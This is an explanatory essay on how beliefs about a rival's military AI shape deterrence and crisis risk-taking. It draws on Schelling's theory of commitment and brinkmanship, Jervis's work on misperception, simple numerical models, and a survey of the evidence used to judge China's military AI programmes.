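# Perceived and Actual Capability in Military AI Competition: Schelling, Resolve and Signalling

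## Why do beliefs about a rival's military AI matter as much as the facts?

Military AI is artificial intelligence that armed forces use for fighting, targeting, intelligence, planning or command. One example is a program that searches hours of drone video and marks each vehicle for a human analyst. In June 2026, President Trump directed the military and the national security agencies to adopt such systems faster, as Weaver (2026) reported in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*. By December, the Pentagon was setting near-term deadlines for a proposed Autonomous Warfare Command, according to Vincent (2026) in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

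Other governments can read these announcements, but they cannot easily see how well the systems work, so they arm, threaten, hold back or attack based on estimates. The political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) described the general problem in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, writing that decision makers act on "the vulnerability they feel, which can differ from the actual situation". A false belief about a rival's AI can therefore lead to an attack, or prevent one, just as a true belief can. The facts matter most once fighting has begun and the systems either perform or fail.

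### What counts as an autonomous weapon

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action. This is close to the Pentagon's definition, as given in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). An example would be a drone that flies to an assigned area, finds a tank with its own sensors and strikes it without anyone approving the strike. The Pentagon treats a weapon as human-supervised if an operator can watch the engagement and halt it, and as semi-autonomous if it engages only targets that an operator has picked. Some guided missiles that steer themselves after launch are semi-autonomous. A very sophisticated AI system may not be a weapon at all, and a fairly simple weapon can be autonomous, because these categories depend on what the human does, not on how advanced the software is.

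Governments have not agreed on an international definition of autonomous weapons, a gap that *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) calls critical. The *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025), a draft by the UN's expert group on these weapons, describes systems that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator's intervention, while the American wording has only "select and engage". A weapon that fires at whatever trips its sensor arguably selects a target without identifying it, so two governments could count the same arsenal differently. A binding treaty might narrow the difference, but after opposition from the United States and Russia, UN talks in November 2026 left open whether any future rules would be binding, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

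The Congressional Research Service notes that American officials have not publicly confirmed whether the United States has or is developing lethal autonomous weapons. Officials have said that the country may have to develop them if its competitors do. The American decision therefore depends partly on what the United States believes about other states' programmes, and other states have to judge any American programme without official confirmation that it exists.

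### Capability, perceived capability and resolve

Actual capability is what a state's forces and systems could do if the state used them, and perceived capability is what a rival believes they could do. Suppose a navy owns a hundred robotic boats whose navigation software fails in rough seas. A rival that has seen only a fair-weather demonstration will rate the boats too highly. The navy may not know about the fault either. Jervis (1988) pointed out in *War and Misperception* that only war can settle what the military balance was. Before a war, both sides rely on estimates, including estimates of their own forces.

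Resolve is how much cost or risk a state will bear rather than give way. In "The Art of Commitment", a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, the economist Thomas Schelling distinguished resolve from capability by retelling a story from Joseph Conrad's novel *The Secret Agent*. A chemist who supplies anarchists with explosives walks freely past the London police. He carries nitroglycerin in his jacket, keeps a hand on the trigger, and says he would blow himself up along with anyone who tried to arrest him. The explosive gives him the capability, but he does not think it protects him by itself. He says, "What is effective is the belief those people have in my will". The police could only find out whether he means it by trying to arrest him, and if he does, they would be killed.

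Two countries of equal strength can make the same threat, and other governments may believe one more than the other because they think states differ in resolve, meaning how much they will sacrifice. It is much less clear how a state gets a reputation for resolve. In his 1982 article *Deterrence and Perception*, Jervis asked whether observers attribute resolve to a leader, a regime or a country, and how fast the reputation decays. He found neither good theory nor solid evidence on either point.

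### Deterrence, compellence and the security dilemma

Deterrence means preventing a rival from acting by making it expect to lose more than it would gain. A state that mines its border and waits is practising deterrence. Compellence, a term Schelling introduced, means using threats to make a rival do something or stop doing something. In June 1945 French troops occupied part of northern Italy against Allied plans. President Truman told Charles de Gaulle that the French army would get no more American supplies until the troops left, and they withdrew.

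Schelling used two cars to explain the difference between deterrence and compellence. A driver who parks across a road can simply wait, because a collision happens only if someone else chooses to cause it. A driver who wants the parked car to move has to drive at it so fast that only the other driver can avoid the crash. Compellence therefore usually needs a first move and a deadline, whereas a deterrent threat can stand indefinitely. Both need an assurance as well as a threat. "One more step and I shoot" gives the other person a reason to stop only if he believes that stopping will keep him safe.

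This assurance is hard to give because of the security dilemma, in which one state's defensive measures make another feel less safe. Jervis used the British navy as an example. Britain needed a fleet large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but a fleet that size could also raid coasts, stop trade and cut off colonies. Germany had colonies and trade to lose, so the British navy could be used to coerce it, whatever Britain intended. An AI system that helps a state detect incoming missiles would raise a similar problem if it could also find a rival's launchers for a first strike.

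### How a belief decides an attack

Suppose that a challenger is thinking of seizing an island, and that the defender relies on autonomous drones to stop a landing. The challenger values the island at 10. It expects to lose 30 if it attacks and meets an effective response, and it counts leaving things as they are as 0. If *p* is the chance of an effective response, the attack is worth on average

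10 × (1 − *p*) − 30 × *p* = 10 − 40*p*.

This is positive whenever *p* is below 0.25, so the challenger attacks when it puts the chance of an effective response below 25%.

An effective response requires the defender to fight and the drones to work. A state that will accept greater losses is more likely to respond, so this example treats resolve as the chance that the defender responds at all. Capability is the chance that a response succeeds. The chance of an effective response is the product of the two. If the challenger puts capability at 50% and resolve at 40%, it expects a 20% chance of an effective response, which makes the attack worth +2, and it attacks.

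Now the defender releases an impressive video of its drones, and the challenger raises its estimate of their capability to 0.8. The product becomes 32%, the attack is worth −2.8, and the challenger holds back, even though the drones are no more capable than before and the defender is no more willing to use them.

The calculation also shows why the stronger side does not automatically deter the weaker one. The Western powers stayed out of Hungary when Soviet troops suppressed the 1956 uprising. Schelling thought they did so because the Soviet Union was strong enough, and likely enough to react, that Hungary did not seem worth the risk. In his view, they did not believe that the Soviet Union was stronger, or that a war would hurt them more than it hurt the Soviet side.

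### Four ways to misjudge a defender

The table uses the same numbers to show four kinds of error, with 0.5 and 0.8 as the low and high figures for capability, and 0.4 and 0.6 for resolve.

| Error | True chance of effective response | Believed chance | What the challenger does | True average value of attacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability overrated | 0.5 × 0.4 = 20% | 0.8 × 0.4 = 32% | Holds back | +2 |
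| Capability underrated | 0.8 × 0.4 = 32% | 0.5 × 0.4 = 20% | Attacks | −2.8 |
| Resolve overrated | 0.5 × 0.4 = 20% | 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% | Holds back | +2 |
| Resolve underrated | 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% | 0.5 × 0.4 = 20% | Attacks | −2 |

A challenger that overrates a defender's capability or resolve is deterred when the facts would not have deterred it. If it underrates either one, it launches an attack it would not have made had it known the facts.

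British planners overrated German capability in the 1930s. They expected German bombers to devastate London at the start of a war, and they overestimated the damage from each ton of bombs by a factor of 25. Jervis found that almost all their analyses extrapolated from the few raids on London in the First World War. They also misread the German air force, which was built mainly to support ground troops and had no plans or aircraft for bombing cities on that scale. Germany did exaggerate its air strength, but British beliefs differed too much from German activity for deception to be the main explanation. Jervis called this "self-deterrence".

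States often underrate a rival's capability because the rival keeps it secret. An alliance, for example, adds to what a state can bring to a war, but it deters only those who know about it. *Causes of War*, a Chicago Policy Review account of research by the political scientists Bas and Schub, describes a dispute in which Serbia did not know that Austria-Hungary had a secret alliance with Germany. The two sides had different expectations of German involvement, which worsened the dispute until Russia arbitrated. Military AI that a state keeps hidden likewise cannot help prevent a war, though it may help the state win one.

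Leaders sometimes try to make a rival overrate their resolve. In 1959 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told the American diplomat Averell Harriman that if the United States sent tanks to hold its position in Berlin, Soviet rockets would "fly automatically". The French strategist Pierre Gallois doubted that Moscow would really launch missiles at Washington over Berlin. Schelling added that Khrushchev may not have had any such missiles. An American official who believed the threat could have overrated both Soviet resolve and capability.

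The most damaging of these historical errors were underestimates of resolve. In the summer of 1939 Hitler doubted that Britain would fight for Poland, and even when he came to expect war, he thought Britain would make peace once Poland had fallen. Japan's leaders in 1941 had no doubt that the United States would fight after Pearl Harbor, but many expected it to fight a limited war and then settle. In the arithmetic, a challenger that underestimates how long the defender will keep fighting also underestimates how much it stands to lose. If it expects to lose 10 instead of 30, it will attack whenever it puts the chance of an effective response below 50%, so a defender it rates at 32% no longer deters it.

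Many errors don't change the challenger's decision. If it rates capability at 0.6 instead of the correct 0.5, the product rises from 20% to 24% and the challenger still attacks. Errors can also cancel out. A challenger that rates capability too high, at 0.8, and resolve too low, at 0.25, still arrives at the correct 20%. A misjudgement changes the decision only if it moves the estimate across the 25% line, and states rarely know where a rival's line is.

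### The drawback of being overrated

The British case suggests that a state should be cautious about wanting its rivals to overrate its military AI. The exaggerated bomber threat helped those who wanted to appease Germany, because it made war look terribly destructive. It also helped their opponents, who used it to argue for a larger British air force and took the supposed size of the German one as proof of aggressive aims. The false belief thus discouraged Britain from fighting but also encouraged it to arm, a reaction that can feed an arms race.

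Overrating the defender can even weaken deterrence. The calculation above valued holding back at 0, which assumes that the challenger feels safe doing so. But if the defender's drones look so capable that the challenger expects to lose ground or be attacked if it waits, it might value waiting at −4. Attacking at a believed 32% is still worth −2.8, which is now the better option, so the same estimate that deterred the challenger before would lead it to attack. According to Jervis, China in 1950 and Japan in 1941 were in roughly this position. Both saw the alternative to fighting as a drastic loss of what they already had, and the United States did not understand this.

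There is some reason to expect governments to overrate a rival's military AI. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, sees a great deal of hype about how the technology will affect deterrence, especially from people in the AI industry. Paul Scharre, who studies autonomous weapons, told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview that AI takes up only about 1% of the US defence budget, and that militaries are really competing to adopt it successfully. A government that judges its rival by talk of an AI arms race could easily overestimate how much AI the rival's forces can use. But a government could also underrate its rival. An Atlantic Council study with NATO's Office of the Chief Scientist concluded that the speed and opacity of AI leave more room for misperception and miscalculation generally.

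### Would accurate beliefs prevent war?

Accurate beliefs about a rival's military AI don't reliably prevent war. In the island example, the challenger that correctly judges the drones, at 20%, is the one that invades. Accurate beliefs prevent attacks that come from underrating a defender, but they also remove the deterrence that a weak defender gets from being overrated. Jervis similarly argued that if Britain and France had understood Hitler in the 1930s, they would have fought him earlier, when the balance favoured them. The war would still have happened, though it would probably have been shorter.

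It is also hard to show that a particular misjudgement caused a particular war. Levy (1983), in *Misperception and the Causes of War*, distinguished errors about capabilities from errors about intentions, and errors about adversaries from errors about third states. He stressed that all of these errors are hard to identify and their effects hard to assess. Beliefs may also result from policies as well as lead to them. The Royal Air Force, which produced much of the intelligence about German bombers, owed its existence as a separate service to the idea that bombing cities wins wars, so it had little reason to question the estimates. An armed service that wants money for its own AI programme may be as slow to doubt reports of a rival's programme.

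Some states go to war knowing the risks. Before Japan attacked Russia in 1904, its army put the chance of winning at about even and its navy expected to lose half its ships. Japan attacked anyway because its leaders thought that its military position was getting worse and that a victory would increase its influence over its neighbours.

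## What did Schelling mean by a competition in risk-taking?

Thomas Schelling argued that disputes between states with large nuclear arsenals become a competition in risk-taking. Each side lets the danger of a shared disaster grow, and the side willing to run the greater risk wins. A war could destroy both states, so neither can sensibly choose one over an island or a border town, yet they still have disputes in which one side must give way. Japan, by contrast, could gamble on war with Russia in 1904 because it would have survived a defeat. Schelling worked out the logic in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) and returned to it in *Arms and Influence* (1966), in a chapter titled "The Manipulation of Risk".

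Other strategists took up the phrase, including Herman Kahn in his 1965 book *On Escalation*. Kahn thought that states hold back from a step up in violence mainly because they fear the other side will react, or overreact, and rarely because of the step's cost.

### Why a threat of mutual destruction is hard to believe

A state that makes a threat hopes never to carry it out. Suppose a rival is about to seize something worth 10 to the threatening state, which would lose 90 in a nuclear war. If the rival goes ahead, the state can either give up the prize or start a war in which it loses nine times as much. The rival can make the same calculation and may conclude that the state won't carry out its threat.

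Schelling imagined a European country with a few nuclear weapons that orders the Soviet Union out of Hungary. The Soviet Union ignores the order because the country cannot persuasively commit itself to a suicidal act. The United States had a similar problem with its promises to fight for its allies. In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling wrote that the Soviets would expect Washington to reconsider at the last moment and give them what his children called "one more chance".

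*Credible Commitments*, a text on strategic threats, shows that a threat can be credible even if it would hurt the person making it more than the opponent, though people often assume otherwise. In Schelling's own example, a man knocks at a door and says he will stab himself on the porch unless he gets $10. The knife would hurt him far more than it would hurt the householder, but like Conrad's chemist, he may get his way if he looks willing to carry out the threat. Schelling thought bloodshot eyes would help him look willing.

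### Burned bridges and the discarded steering wheel

Commitment means limiting one's own later choices so that others will believe a threat or promise. Schelling recalled in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that he had the idea in graduate school, while reading reviews of *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*.

Schelling's simplest case is a man who would pay $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. Saying that $16,000 is his limit doesn't prove it. But suppose he makes an enforceable bet with a third person that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more. Any higher price would then cost him over $21,000 in total, which is more than he is willing to pay. If the seller knows about the bet, she can take $16,000 or lose the sale.

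An army that burns the bridge behind it does the same thing. An enemy may keep advancing if it expects the defenders to retreat across the bridge, but once the bridge is gone it has to consider how they will act when they can only fight. Schelling thought the Chinese Nationalist leader Chiang Kai-shek had put himself in this position by moving many of his best troops to Quemoy, an island close to the Communist-held mainland. They could hardly have withdrawn under fire, and the United States would probably have had to help them.

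The game of chicken shows the same logic. Russell, in *Common sense and nuclear warfare*, described two fast cars heading towards each other along a white line, each driver waiting for the other to swerve, and compared this to the policy of the American and Soviet governments. The New Statesman notes that a driver could gain by seeming irrational, perhaps by pretending to be drunk or even throwing the steering wheel out of the window, which would leave only the other driver able to swerve. Schelling used a legal term for that other driver's position, the "last clear chance" to avoid the crash, and observed that in strategy the advantage often goes to whoever leaves that chance to the opponent.

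Commitments can fail in several ways. The other driver has to see the wheel thrown out in time. If both drivers throw out their wheels at once, they crash, and Schelling described a milder version in which two bargainers post binding offers that cross in the mail. Some commitments can also be undone. The seller of the house could find the third person and pay him a small sum to cancel the bet. A government can usually reverse its own orders, and its rivals know that, so one proposed remedy is to let a machine launch the weapons.

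### The threat that leaves something to chance

Schelling's other answer was what he called a threat that leaves something to chance. A state takes steps that could lead to a catastrophe but does not fully control whether they do, so no one has to choose disaster. If one person in a rowing boat says "Row, or I'll tip the boat over and drown us both", the other will not believe it. But if the first starts rocking the boat, it may tip over whether or not he wants it to, so the second has a good reason to start rowing.

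This differs from telling a rival that one *may* retaliate, because a state that says so still has to decide, and its rival can guess that it will decide not to. The uncertainty has to come from something outside the state's control, such as a false alarm, a panicky officer or a misunderstood order. Schelling thought crises make all of these more likely, so a state that starts a crisis raises the risk of a war that nobody has decided on.

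Schelling pictured the brink of war as a curved slope on which two rivals stand roped together. If they stood at the edge of a cliff instead, neither would believe the other's threat to jump. On the slope, each step one of them takes down makes it a little more likely that he slips and drags the other with him, though neither knows exactly how likely. He can therefore frighten his rival even though he very much wants not to fall, and the rival can end the danger by giving in.

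In Schelling's example, the small European country could make its threat work this way by sending one missile a day over the Soviet Union, carrying a nuclear weapon and a random device that might set it off. The Soviets protest, and the country sends another the next day. Schelling meant this as an analogy for less extraordinary actions, above all limited war. Strategists had usually described American troops in Europe as a tripwire, meaning forces stationed where an attack would kill them and so draw their state into the fight. On this view, the wire either sets off a general war or does nothing. Schelling proposed a series of wires instead, each connected to a chance mechanism, so that an invader faces growing danger as it advances.

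A state can also use chance to reduce a threat that is too large to believe. In the simple model Schelling used in 1960, a small chance of a large punishment works the same way as the certainty of a proportionately smaller one. The physicist Leo Szilard wanted to reduce the punishment itself instead. He suggested that the United States publish a "price list" of the Soviet cities it would destroy if the Soviet Union attacked particular countries, and he accepted that America would probably lose cities of similar size in return. Schelling disagreed with the proposal, as Anne-Marie Slaughter recounts in her introduction to *Arms and Influence*.

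A threat can also carry too much risk. Suppose a hitchhiker pulls a gun, and the driver speeds up and refuses to slow down until the hitchhiker throws it out of the window. Both might die in the few seconds before he does. If speeding made a crash certain, the driver would have no reason to try it. Limiting the risk matters most for compellence, because the danger starts as soon as a state makes the threat and lasts until the rival complies.

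### How much risk will a state accept?

Suppose winning a dispute is worth *V* to a state, conceding is worth 0, and the disaster would cost *D*. The state expects its rival to give in unless disaster comes first. If the chance of disaster is *r*, standing firm is worth on average

*V*(1 − *r*) − *Dr*.

This is at least 0, the value of conceding, as long as *r* is no greater than

*V* / (*V* + *D*).

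With *D* = 90, a state that values the prize at 10 will accept a risk of up to 10/100, or 10%. A state that values it at 5 will accept up to 5/95, or about 5.3%. If the risk reaches 7%, only the second state gives way.

Schelling reached the same ratio by asking how small a threat could be and still work. He set the value of the prize to the threatened side at 1 and its punishment at *X*, and found that the chance of punishment had to exceed 1/(1 + *X*). For the state that values the prize at 5, a loss of 90 is 18 times the prize, so the threshold is 1/19, or about 5.3%. Any risk between 5.3% and 10% is therefore too high for that state but tolerable for its more determined rival, which does best near the bottom of that range because it has to run the risk too.

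This formula does not include military strength. The state that values the prize at 10 can win it with weaker forces, as long as it can create the danger and its rival cannot remove it. Schelling therefore thought that a threat to fight a limited war might work even when the state making it had little hope of winning that war.

The formula covers a single risk, but in a long crisis a state faces a series of small ones, and surviving the first few does not reduce the next. Schelling compared this to Russian roulette, which is no safer for someone who has played it once. Six risks of 2% combine to about 11.4%, more than either state in the example would have accepted in one step. Each state may keep going because it thinks its rival is about to quit.

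### When neither side knows what the other will bear

If both states knew all these numbers, the one with the 5.3% limit would concede at the start, and neither would run any risk. In practice each government knows how much it values the prize but has to guess how much its rival does. Each also has a reason to exaggerate, since a rival will give up sooner if it thinks the other side values the prize at 10 rather than 3. In a 1988 article, Powell modelled a brinkmanship crisis as a sequence of moves in which each state is uncertain of the other's resolve.

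A small change to the formula accounts for this uncertainty. Suppose a state thinks there is only a chance *q* that its rival will give in after the next step, and plans to concede if the rival does not. The most it will risk on that step is *qV* / (*qV* + *D*). A state that values the prize at 10 but puts *q* at 40% will accept 4/94, or about 4.3%. A rival that values the prize at only 5 but feels certain of winning will accept 5.3%. If the step carries a 5% risk, the state that values the prize twice as much gives way. A state can therefore win a contest of nerve through overconfidence, or lose one by overrating its rival's resolve.

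A state that knowingly accepts a 6% chance of losing 90 reveals that it values the prize at more than 5.7, even if it is sure to win as long as disaster is avoided. But two states may both value the prize at 10 while each believes the other values it at only 5. Both then stand firm at 6%, each expecting the other to back down, and they risk disaster without settling the dispute.

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 showed how little each side can know about the other. Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2023), in *We haven't got but one more day*, recount that the Soviet leadership decided on the first Monday, before President Kennedy had announced his blockade, that it would not let the crisis lead to war. By Thursday it was ready to withdraw its missiles in return for an American promise not to invade Cuba. Washington knew none of this. Khrushchev seems to have been encouraged by the navy's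 gentle enforcement of the blockade and by a newspaper column proposing a trade, and on Saturday he also demanded the removal of the American missiles in Turkey. That day a missile brought down an American spy plane over Cuba, and Kennedy's advisers were planning an air strike for the following Monday or Tuesday.

Dixit and colleagues modelled the crisis as a game of chicken played over time, with both sides making threats. They found the risks "frighteningly high" when they used numbers consistent with the estimates of people involved.

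### Could a state only pretend to raise the risk?

A state wants its rival to believe in the danger, but would prefer not to be in danger itself. It could claim to be losing control of events while keeping them under control. If a rival that will accept a risk of up to 5.3% believes the risk is 6%, it concedes, even if the true risk is close to zero. However, the rival can anticipate the trick, and may then dismiss a real danger as a bluff.

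Schelling wrote that a government cannot simply announce that yesterday it was 2% ready for all-out war and today it is 7%. It has to do things that leave everyone less sure the conflict will stay limited, such as introducing new weapons, bringing in a headstrong ally or widening the area of fighting. His ideal device was a black box with a roulette wheel inside that might start a war on any given day. The owner would show the Soviets that he could not switch it off.

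Real governments have nothing like that box. A rival can see ships and troops move but cannot tell how tightly their commanders control them. Brinkmanship is therefore a much less dependable technique, but the objection does not show that crises are safe. In the Cuban crisis, leaders on both sides wanted more caution than their forces showed. A government that thinks it is only pretending to lose control may be running a larger risk than it knows.

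### What happens when stronger forces also raise the risk?

Standard accounts of brinkmanship give the military balance almost no role. In *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power*, Powell (2015) objected that they do so largely by assumption. In some crises, leaders have faced a trade-off in which committing more force makes them more likely to win the fighting but also makes the fighting more likely to get out of hand. Powell built this trade-off into a model of brinkmanship.

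An example shows how it affects a challenger deciding what to send against an island. The challenger values the island at 10, a nuclear war is worth −90 to either side, and losing the fighting is worth 0. The table gives the average value of fighting to the challenger and to two possible defenders, one that values the island at 5 and one that values it at 30.

| Force sent | Challenger's chance of winning if the war stays conventional | Risk of nuclear war | Value to challenger | Value to defender at 5 | Value to defender at 30 |
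|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 40% | 2% | +2.1 | +1.1 | +15.8 |
| Large | 70% | 8% | −0.8 | −5.8 | +1.1 |

Either defender will fight a small force. A large force frightens off the defender that values the island at 5, and the challenger gets its 10 without a battle. But the defender that values the island at 30 fights anyway, leaving the challenger worse off than if it had done nothing. With these numbers, sending the large force is worthwhile only if the challenger thinks the chance of facing the more determined defender is below about 73%. This matches one of Powell's main results, that the challenger uses less military power the more likely it is that the defender has the greater resolve.

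Schram (2025), in *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, agreed that force affects risk but argued that the effect depends on how long the war lasts. Evenly matched armies tend to fight for longer, which leaves more time for a false alarm, or for a strike on communications that a rival needs to control its nuclear weapons. In his model the chance that a war ends in a nuclear exchange is

*n* / (*n* + *α*/[*p*(1 − *p*)]),

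where *p* is the defender's chance of winning a conventional war, *n* is the rate at which wars turn nuclear, and *α* sets how quickly they end by ordinary means. Take *n* as 0.01 a week and *α* as 0.025. A defender with a 10% chance of winning then faces a nuclear risk of about 3.5%. If it builds up its army until the odds are even, the risk rises to about 9.1%. If it continues to 90%, the risk falls back to 3.5%, because the war would be short.

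The nuclear danger therefore does not always help a defender, because it makes war worse for both sides. The defender may manage with fewer troops because the challenger has more to fear from war, but it may also need more troops before it is willing to fight at all. Schram used this to explain why the Eisenhower administration found it hard to replace large conventional forces with nuclear weapons. He also suggested that the Soviet Union crushed the Hungarian uprising so forcefully in 1956 partly because a quick end left less time for an accident. Powell's model mostly predicts restraint, which Schram thinks fits the Kargil War between India and Pakistan better than it fits Hungary.

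### Do nuclear threats work?

The political scientists Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann found that nuclear weapons are poor tools of compellence, which means getting another state to give in to a demand. They studied the question in the article *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* and in *Standoffs*, a chapter of their book on the subject. They reasoned that a target gives in without a fight when it faces certain defeat or when winning would require too much sacrifice. Nuclear weapons are of little use for conquering territory, and threats to use them as punishment are hard to believe, which is the problem Schelling began with.

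This counts against the idea that a little shared danger is enough to solve the problem. If it were enough, nuclear states should be noticeably good at making others back down. It counts less against Schelling's claims about deterrence, because he thought compellence was harder.

Matthew Kroenig, another political scientist, disagrees with them. He holds that nuclear coercion works and that the state with the superior arsenal has an advantage. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) quotes him calling the nuclear crisis "the primary arena in which nuclear-armed states settle important international disputes". The acceptable-risk formula shows how superiority could matter. If a larger arsenal could destroy some of the rival's missiles before launch, a state might expect to lose 60 in a nuclear war instead of 90. The highest risk it would accept for a prize worth 10 would then rise from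 10% to about 14%.

The historical record does not easily decide between them. As *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* points out, researchers have to choose which cases to count and allow for selection effects. A state that expects to lose a crisis may never start one, so the crises that occur are a skewed sample. The Cuban missile crisis fits more than one explanation. The United States had far more missiles that could reach its opponent, and the Soviet Union withdrew. But Kennedy was also defending a position close to home, and his Defense Secretary, Robert McNamara, thought the missiles in Cuba had not changed the military balance at all.

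There is better evidence that the fear of escalation restrains conventional fighting. In *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict*, Kroenig and Trager (2015) tested the stability-instability paradox, the idea that states fight more conventional wars when the nuclear balance between them is more stable. Using a new dataset of nuclear capabilities, they found that several measures of stability were associated with a substantially higher probability of conventional conflict. We would expect this if states hold back partly because a small war might become a nuclear one. The finding does not show that a state can use the same fear to make a rival give up something it already holds, and on that question Sechser and Fuhrmann's scepticism seems safer.

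### Where capability comes back in

A competition in risk-taking still requires military forces, and what those forces can do affects how far each side will go. *Threading the Needle* (2025) sets two conditions for using conventional force to coerce a nuclear-armed rival. The challenger needs a conventional option that can succeed without crossing the thresholds that would bring escalation, and it needs a strong nuclear retaliatory capability. If a state cannot retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack, which is called a second-strike capability, its rival has less to fear from escalating.

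A belief about military AI, even a false one, could change any of these estimates. Suppose a government becomes convinced that its AI can find most of a rival's missile launchers before they fire. It lowers its estimate of *D* from 90 to 40, and for a prize worth 10 it will now accept a risk of 20% rather than 10%. If the system does not work, *D* is still 90, and the government is standing firm at twice the risk it would have accepted had it known. The rival, which knows that its launchers are well hidden, may still expect the government to back down at 10%.

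## How well can a state judge a rival's military AI?

A state can often find out which AI systems a rival's armed forces are buying, but it is much harder to find out how well those systems would work in a war. The US Department of Defense's annual report on China, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People’s Republic of China* (2025), gives estimates for large weapons with some confidence. According to Noury (2025), in *China’s military buildup makes US increasingly vulnerable, DOD says*, the department estimated that China had a nuclear stockpile in the "low 600s" at the end of 2024 and would have nine aircraft carriers by 2035. DefenseScoop's *New Pentagon report on China’s military notes Beijing’s progress on LLMs* (2025) reports that the department also wrote that Beijing had been catching up with the United States on generative AI, but a government could know all this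 without knowing whether a Chinese drone could find a ship.

### Why AI is harder to assess than missiles

Satellites can photograph missile silos and aircraft carriers, but AI is harder to judge this way because it is mostly software. Two drones that look identical from above may run very different programs. Their owner can also replace those programs overnight, making earlier estimates out of date.

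Analysts often mistake equipment for capability, even when the weapons are visible. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, pointed out that the Pentagon defines a capability as the ability to complete a task, so a tank is not in itself a capability. He borrowed an example from the strategist Edward Luttwak, in which Soviet designers piled missiles, guns and antennas on the decks of their warships, while American designers put missiles in silos inside the hull. The American ships were better but looked less impressive. Luttwak described advanced weapons in peacetime as "black boxes", and Holmes applied the term to China's newer destroyers, which resemble American ones and may or may not match them.

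A state can't be sure from test results how well a rival's AI would perform in combat. A program that recognises tanks in clear photographs may fail when a crew drapes its tank in netting or the enemy jams a drone's radio link.

Armed forces also build on civilian models, which makes some of their AI harder to assess and some of it easier. Users can download an open-weight model, whose developer has published the numbers the model learned in training, and run it privately. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on China, noted that someone can download such a model once, then adapt it, rename it and pass it into other products. But American agencies can download these models too, and the US standards agency, NIST, identified one from the Chinese company Zhipu as the most capable open-weight model yet for cyber operations. American analysts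 can therefore measure what the Chinese military starts with, though they can't see what it adds afterwards or which sensors and weapons it connects to the model.

Such tests also show analysts what a system can do, which is more useful than a ranking. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) assessed systems from seven Chinese developers and argued for judging them this way, not just by how far they trail American ones. A model six months behind the leader may still be able to break into a power company's network.

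### What each kind of evidence can show

Suppose an analyst wants to know whether a rival has a working AI system for finding ships. She estimates a 60% chance that the rival has acquired the software. If it has, she estimates a 50% chance that it has connected the software to its sensors and trained crews to use it. If it has done both, she estimates a 40% chance that the system would work against an enemy that hides its ships and jams sensors. Multiplying these gives a 12% chance that the rival has a working system. If she then found a contract proving that the rival had bought the software, her estimate would rise only to 20%.

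Contract notices are good evidence for the first step. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* drew on 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, published in 2023 and 2024. The notices list 1,560 winning organisations, of which only 338 won more than one contract. State-owned companies and research institutions with long-standing ties to the PLA were still the leading winners.

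The House committees used similar procurement records, which IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) described. In October 2024 the PLA sought Zhipu's models for an office network. In January 2026 it sought servers for a command information system that would support work with two other Chinese models, Qwen and DeepSeek. In a July 2026 notice, it specified DeepSeek for a cyber range, where staff practise on computer systems, and requested help with "intelligent attack". The committees identified no live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek. In another July notice, the PLA sought a model to help write medical records, so a simple count of its AI purchases would exaggerate how much of its AI is for fighting.

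Research papers show what a military's scientists are trying to do. In July 2026 Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents for *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (AsiaOne, 2026). It found wide use of distillation, in which developers train a smaller model on the outputs of a more powerful one. Researchers at the PLA's National University of Defence Technology used distillation to shrink an image-processing model to fit on a drone, which could then help with targeting even after losing contact with its base. Researchers at the Academy of Military Sciences ran a target-recognition model on tactical hardware during simulated operations with drones, ships and unmanned submarines.

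These results are closer to combat than a purchase is, but a simulated enemy hides only in the ways its programmers thought of. Papers can also understate what a military can do, because they appear late and leave out secret work. In 2025, one PLA unit published a paper on using GPT-3.5, which OpenAI released in 2022, to summarise military source code. The unit may have moved on to something much better by the time anyone read the paper.

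Computing capacity limits how much AI a country can train and run. Strider's *China AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025) counted more than 750 exaflops (billion billion calculations per second) of projected capacity in China, against an official goal of 105 for 2025. Strider, which sells this kind of intelligence, linked 88 of the 856 organisations involved to the PLA, the defence industry or bodies under American sanctions. The same data centre can train a targeting program or run a bank's chatbot, so total capacity doesn't show how much computing the military uses.

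Analysts also have to guess which chips a rival's systems use. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), the Pentagon's report said that export controls had constrained China's AI industry but that smugglers had probably supplied American chips to companies such as DeepSeek and Huawei. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026), which drew on Chinese procurement contracts from July 2025 to January 2026, also found that China was still obtaining restricted chips.

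Parades are weaker evidence than any of the above. China has publicly displayed autonomous drones, AI-powered naval weapons and robot dogs, but experts told Euronews that the extent of its military AI remained unclear (*‘AI is the key to global power status’*, 2026). Spectators watching a robot dog walk cannot tell whether a soldier is steering it by remote control.

AI companies sometimes see how customers use their models. *Chinese military researchers and tech giants caught using Claude* (Tom's Hardware, September 2026) reported that Chinese military researchers had used Anthropic's model to write 16 tools for suppressing Taiwan's air defences. A company can tell from its logs that someone wrote such tools, but not whether they would work against Taiwanese radar. It also sees only the use of its own products.

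Battlefield use is the best evidence, and any observer can learn from it. American intelligence agencies judged in 2025 that the war in Ukraine had given Russia a "wealth of lessons" about fighting Western weapons, according to Dawn's *China poses top military cyber threat to US*. China has not fought a major war since 1979, so anyone judging the PLA has to rely on its exercises and encounters with its forces.

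### From buying AI to fighting with it

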